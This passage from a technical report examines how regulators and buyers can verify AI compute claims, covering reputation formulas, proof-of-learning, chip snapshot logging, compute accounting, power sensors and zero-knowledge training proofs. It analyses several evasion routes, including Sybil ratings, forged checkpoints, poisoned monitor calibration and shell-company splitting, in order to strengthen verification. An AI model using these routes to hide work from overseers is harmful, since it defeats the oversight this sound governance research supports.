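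QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* is one such score. Where the registry for independent checks isn't available, it is

score = 0.5882 × feedback + 0.2353 × Sybil resistance + 0.1765 × reliability.

Feedback is the average of accepted ratings. Sybil resistance is the number of different reviewers divided by the number of ratings, as a percentage. Reliability is the percentage of ratings that reviewers have not withdrawn.

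An attacker with ten new wallets can give its agent one perfect rating from each, for a total of about 3 cents at the median cost on Base. All three parts of the score are then 100, so the agent scores 100 with "medium" confidence. QuickNode has two filters against floods of fake ratings, but one applies only to agents with at least 20 ratings, and the other only to an agent with more than 30% of all ratings in a category. An honest agent with five loyal customers who have each given it ten ratings, with an average of 95, scores only 76. Its Sybil resistance is 10 because the formula penalizes repeat ratings from the same reviewer, while fake reviewers who each post once raise the score.

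Iftode multiplies three factors: the flow of trust from known participants, the integrity of the agent's records, and the number of different partners, capped at five. An agent with no connection to a known participant scores zero, which protects well against isolated groups of fake accounts. But an attacker with one real connection can invent the other four partners. The draft also appears to contain an error. Its formula divides the flow measure, which runs from 0 to 1, by 3, so only the known participants themselves can score above one third.

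*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) fixes only a score's format, which is a signed and dated number between 0 and 1. Each issuer chooses its own formula, as credit bureaus do, so a 0.9 from one issuer may mean something quite different from a 0.9 from another.

| System | Main input | Does the cost of a job count? |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 average | Ratings | No |
| QuickNode | Ratings, plus independent checks where available | No |
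| Iftode | Records signed by both parties | No, every interaction counts as one |
| Ramji and colleagues | Payments | Only through the price |
| Hood | The issuer's choice | The issuer decides |

ERC-8004's registry for independent checks would be a natural place for compute attestations. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains by May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also reports that it held little meaningful data. Where the registry is available, QuickNode takes a plain average of the results, so a provider can fail a large check and still score well if it passes many small ones. Suppose a provider scores 100 on each of 999 single-request checks, then 0 on a batch of 1,000 similar requests. The plain average is 99.9, while weighting the checks by reference cost gives about 50.

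Even a perfect compute score would not measure answer quality. Llama 3 70B got about 88% of school maths problems right in the test described earlier, so 1,000 fully verified answers to such problems would include about 120 wrong ones. The score also does not measure honesty in general, since a provider could run every request correctly and sell its customers' prompts. A composite that averages computation with ratings would let a provider make up for bad answers by running more jobs. Buyers should see verified computation, answer quality and any record of misconduct as separate figures.

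## Verifying claims about training runs and data centres

Regulators worry less about exaggerated claims than about hidden work. Perfect evidence for every declared job doesn't help if a developer left one out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier four tasks. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they follow the rules. For undeclared work, it must confirm that known data centres have no unexplained capacity and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks the verifier does worst.

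### Proof-of-learning

A model starts training with random weights. At each step it processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights slightly, often many thousands of times. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using this history as evidence. They were thinking of disputes over stolen models, where only the real trainer should have the intermediate weights, and of companies that pay others to train for them. The method works as follows:

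1. The trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples it used at each step, and their hashes.
2. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and has it timestamped.
3. The verifier tests whether the first weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the consecutive checkpoints that lie furthest apart and repeats the training between them. A forger who made up a few checkpoints would probably have had to make large jumps.
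5. The verifier accepts if its weights end up close enough to the saved ones.

Repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights would not work. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Rounding differences built up until the two results were 96% as far apart as two independently trained models. Deterministic software reduced this to 57%. When they repeated single steps, the error was about 0.1%. Repeating the run in segments from saved checkpoints, with one checkpoint per pass through the data (390 steps), kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

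Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers found forgeries that take less work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two kinds. One uses starting weights that look random but were chosen to be close to the finished ones. The other uses artificial training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method and concluded that a full fix depends on a better understanding of how training works.

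Even without these weaknesses, proof-of-learning would suit a model's owner better than a regulator. It is meant to stop forgers who want to use less compute than the original training took, but a developer hiding a forbidden dataset may be willing to use more.

### Logging what each chip held in memory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed verifying training runs by starting from the chips instead of the model. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software would save a copy of the model weights held in its memory and store a hash of them where the owner couldn't change it. The owner would keep records of every training run. An inspector who later picked that chip would ask the owner which run produced the hashed weights, and check the answer by methods like proof-of-learning. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could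 build up an unregistered stock.

The inspector needs to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose the run lasts a year and uses a share q of an organisation's chips, and each chip saves f snapshots a day. To catch the run with probability p from snapshots up to 30 days old, the number of inspections per year is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−30f))).

With f = 0.1, a chip has a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot in 30 days. A training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year at their full rated speed. If the organisation owns 100,000 of these chips, the run uses 0.3% of them (q), and a 90% chance of detection takes 771 inspections a year. In real training, chips reach half their rated speed or less, so the run would need at least twice as many chips and the inspector would need about half as many inspections.

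A snapshot from the first 10²⁵ FLOP of a run does not show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit estimated that a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If the limit stays at 10²⁵, the estimate grows in proportion to the world's total computing capacity, so it could soon be out of date.

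Physical inspection matters because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its logging software, but would struggle to hide the damage from tampering. Chips sold without the necessary security features are a bigger gap in verification. Chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, are also a bigger gap, because Shavit found no reliable way to tell from the chip whether a job was AI training.

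### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues tried to repair the step in which the verifier checks the owner's records. In their scheme, the trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the seed, and therefore the weights and the order, so a forger can't adjust the data to suit a checkpoint they already have.

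They also found an inexpensive test of whether the trainer really used the declared data. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they have never seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. The verifier measures it for a declared example d at a checkpoint W:

M = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of the model's prediction error. If M doesn't jump at the checkpoint straight after d's turn, the trainer probably skipped it. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, sampling 1% or 10% of the examples was enough to see the pattern. With 1% of the examples, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training.

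This test is good at catching a trainer that claims more data than it used, but it can't catch one that leaves data out, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to test. Retraining a segment between two checkpoints can reveal them. In the GPT-2 tests, it exposed the addition of 5% more data from a different source to one of the 18 segments. But repeating each segment takes about an eighteenth of the original computation, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during training, and it requires the verifier to see the data and the weights.

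No check of a declared run can reveal a second run on other chips. To detect one, the verifier has to account for those chips' time.

### Compute accounting

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a cloud customer has used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* extends the idea to proving that an operator did not carry out a forbidden run. The operator presents verified receipts for all its work, none of them for such a run, and shows that they add up to the data centre's total capacity.

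Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and reports on 90 days. At the rated speed they could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

No real job reaches that speed. Utilisation is the share of it that goes into useful model operations, and Baker and colleagues say that about 50% is common in training. If the verifier has confirmed 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared training, the unexplained remainder depends on the utilisation it assumes:

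| Assumed utilisation | Possible work (FLOP) | Unexplained remainder (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Less than zero |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 40% utilisation, the operator could not have hidden a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 50% it could have. At 35%, it appears to have done more work than its chips can do. Each percentage point corresponds to 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so an error of 13 points is enough to hide the run, or 1.3 points with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. On 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a variation of that size over the whole period would amount to 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

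To be safe, the verifier could assume a high utilisation, but then an honest operator with slower software couldn't account for the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, or forbidding anyone to exceed it.

A verifier can also estimate the computation by measuring the chips' electricity use and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number depends on the number format, memory traffic, cooling and wear, so the verifier may only be able to give one estimate for a chip if it was training and another if it was serving customers. The estimate also includes any recomputation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) instead proposes putting meters on the chips to count clock cycles or similar signs of activity, and giving each chip its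 own key.

Accounting for compute is harder in data centres that serve customers, because generating text leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If the 10,000 chips did verified inference at 10% of their rated speed, 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain unexplained, though an operator could not use all of that for training.

An operator can also free compute for a hidden run by overstating its declared work. If it answers with the 8B model but claims to have used the 70B model, it frees about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per 1,000 requests. To hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, it would have to do this for about 360 million requests a day. The earlier checks on inference therefore matter to regulators too.

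### Watching a chip's power supply

An outside sensor might detect training directly. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model, fitted only to permitted work (idling and inference) and given no examples of training, flagged anything different.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. One disguise ran training as a second process alongside inference, using the capacity inference left spare. In a continuous test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. Kimpson also summarises two earlier studies whose classifiers, unlike this model, learned from examples of training. Those classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate, but their detection rates fell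 below 50% for some disguises they had not seen.

These results are strong, but they come from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to beat the detector. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would need to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

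The greatest weakness is the calibration, which the verifier records on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5% of the calibration recordings would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains during calibration, those readings raise the level. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration made the monitor miss every window of one disguised run. The monitor still flagged undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an obvious test would not have revealed the problem.

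### Joining network records to zero-knowledge proofs

Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed in June 2026 to reduce the trainer's overhead to between 2% and 10%, by proving only random samples of the run. It is a design with estimated costs, and nobody has built it yet. It would work like this:

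1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and each step's hashes join a chain.
3. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the traffic between servers. This ties the developer's records to work that physically took place.
4. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to at the start. The seed selects steps, layers and individual numbers.
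5. The developer repeats the selected calculations and proves that they match both sets of hashes.

Unlike the inference proofs described earlier, which use integers, these proofs would check the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed. If 1% of the entries in a matrix product were wrong, sampling 4,605 entries would miss all the errors with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The checks would cover the run as a whole much less thoroughly. If 1% of all steps were false, a sample of 1,000 steps would miss them all about four times in 100,000. With the same sample size, a single false step in a run of a million would go undetected 99.9% of the time.

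Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe simpler checks for compute thresholds. A larger model than declared would not fit the committed dimensions. Extra steps would show up as extra network traffic. If a developer used ten times the declared data, 90% of sampled batches would fail, so two samples would catch it 99% of the time. These checks cover only the cluster the auditor is watching.

The cost estimate also depends on how much of each step the auditor samples. By the paper's figures, a proof covering every layer of one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. A thousand such proofs would take most of a year, so most challenges would have to cover only part of a step.

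The paper lists thirteen open problems:

| Area | What researchers still have to do |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Find a faster check for floating-point matrix products; make each multiplication cheaper to prove; prove the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Make the backward pass of attention deterministic with under 5% overhead; describe the rounding of different GPUs in a standard form |
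| Independent witnesses | Build an open network device that can hash 400 gigabits per second; match network traffic to the model's values; observe traffic inside a server; distinguish hardware faults from tampering |
| Other kinds of training | Cover mixture-of-experts models; cover reinforcement learning; cover runs spread over several data centres |
| Tools | Convert ordinary training code into the committed description |

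The backward pass is the riskiest part. Nobody has produced a proof of it for a full language model in floating point, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign. Hardware faults are a less obvious problem. The same researchers estimate that a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 silent errors. Even an honest developer's records would therefore contain some wrong values, so a dishonest developer could pass off tampering as hardware faults.

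They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. That seems optimistic, since it depends on progress on several of these problems at once. The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which many leading developers now use.

### How soon an international agreement could rely on these methods

Scher and Thiergart conclude that, given enough political will, countries could probably verify many agreements on AI even at short notice, because on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. But they call it difficult to prove that known chips are not doing a large training run. The table combines their estimates with those of Baker and colleagues and of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

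| Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if countries allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Soon, but the effect depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Probably minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
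| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About three years to a prototype |
| Security features in chips, network taps and power sensors that can withstand a hostile state | No date; substantial research first |

Limiting data links is the most promising technical option because the verifier doesn't need to see any code. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. A 500-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text, but in the simplest form of distributed training, each group would have to send an update for every weight, which is 140 gigabytes per step for a 70B model at 16 bits. Better distributed training methods could shrink that difference, and Scher and Thiergart count them among the main difficulties for verification in general.

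Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that an employer can't tell who reported a violation. They would combine such programmes with the technical methods to form six largely independent layers of checks. Their report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and most of these layers would miss smaller projects.

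### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶, as did a US executive order revoked in 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the EU relies on developers to report their own totals.

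An outsider can check only part of a developer's report of its training compute. For an open 70B model, an outsider can count the parameters but can't tell from the finished weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a developer that reports 20 trillion tokens has declared 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If it actually used 25 trillion, the total was 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. With a closed model, an outsider can't confirm the parameter count either.

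A regulator that knows how many chips a company has can rule out some runs without seeing any records. The 10,000 chips in the example can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days even at their full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, they would need 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 29 days to reach 10²⁵. At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ in three days. A regulator can therefore police the higher threshold much more easily by counting chips, while the lower one requires detailed accounts from every large operator.

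Estimates from chip time are too rough to settle cases near a threshold. With the average 1.4-fold gap mentioned earlier, a declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would do better to use these estimates to decide which developers to inspect.

### Who did the training

A training run may involve up to four parties: the company that owns the chips, the cloud company that rents them out, the tenant that uses them, and whoever controls the tenant. Each kind of evidence identifies a different party.

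In Shavit's scheme, the inspector compares the chip's serial number with the register to confirm that the registered owner still has the chip. A signed hardware report likewise identifies the chip but not the customer. The cloud company knows which account used the chip and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single job, even if the cloud company can't see what the customer ran. A customer that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year can't have done a 10²⁵ FLOP run on that cloud that year.

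An owner can evade this limit by using shell companies. Suppose five tenants with the same owner each rent 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a different cloud. Each is far below 10²⁵, but their total is 1.25 × 10²⁵. If they take turns training the same model, an auditor can detect this from the starting weights. Proof-of-learning requires a run that begins from an existing model to have a proof for that model, so the auditor can follow the chain back and add up the total. A tenant could claim that it started from random weights, but in tests by Jia and colleagues, ordinary trained weights failed the randomness check after an average of seven steps for one model and one step for another. The scheme by Choi and colleagues is safer because the seed determines the starting weights.

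If the tenants train at the same time and exchange updates, none of them has a complete record. Shavit proposes treating firms that pool their chips as one large organisation and sampling from the combined stock. This takes far more inspections, so it is practical only for the largest runs. For smaller runs, cloud companies have to find out who controls each customer, and a regulator has to add up the accounts by owner.

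The same question affects a cost-weighted score, because the chip owner, the cloud company and the tenant could each claim credit for one run based on a true account of their part in it. No published standard settles this, but one workable rule is to give the run a single job number and record each party's role. The cloud company would sign for the chips and hours, and the tenant for the training record and the commitments to the starting and final weights. To name the organisation that trained the model, a verifier would need both statements and evidence of who controls the tenant. If the cloud company and the tenant have the same owner, their two signatures provide no more assurance than one.
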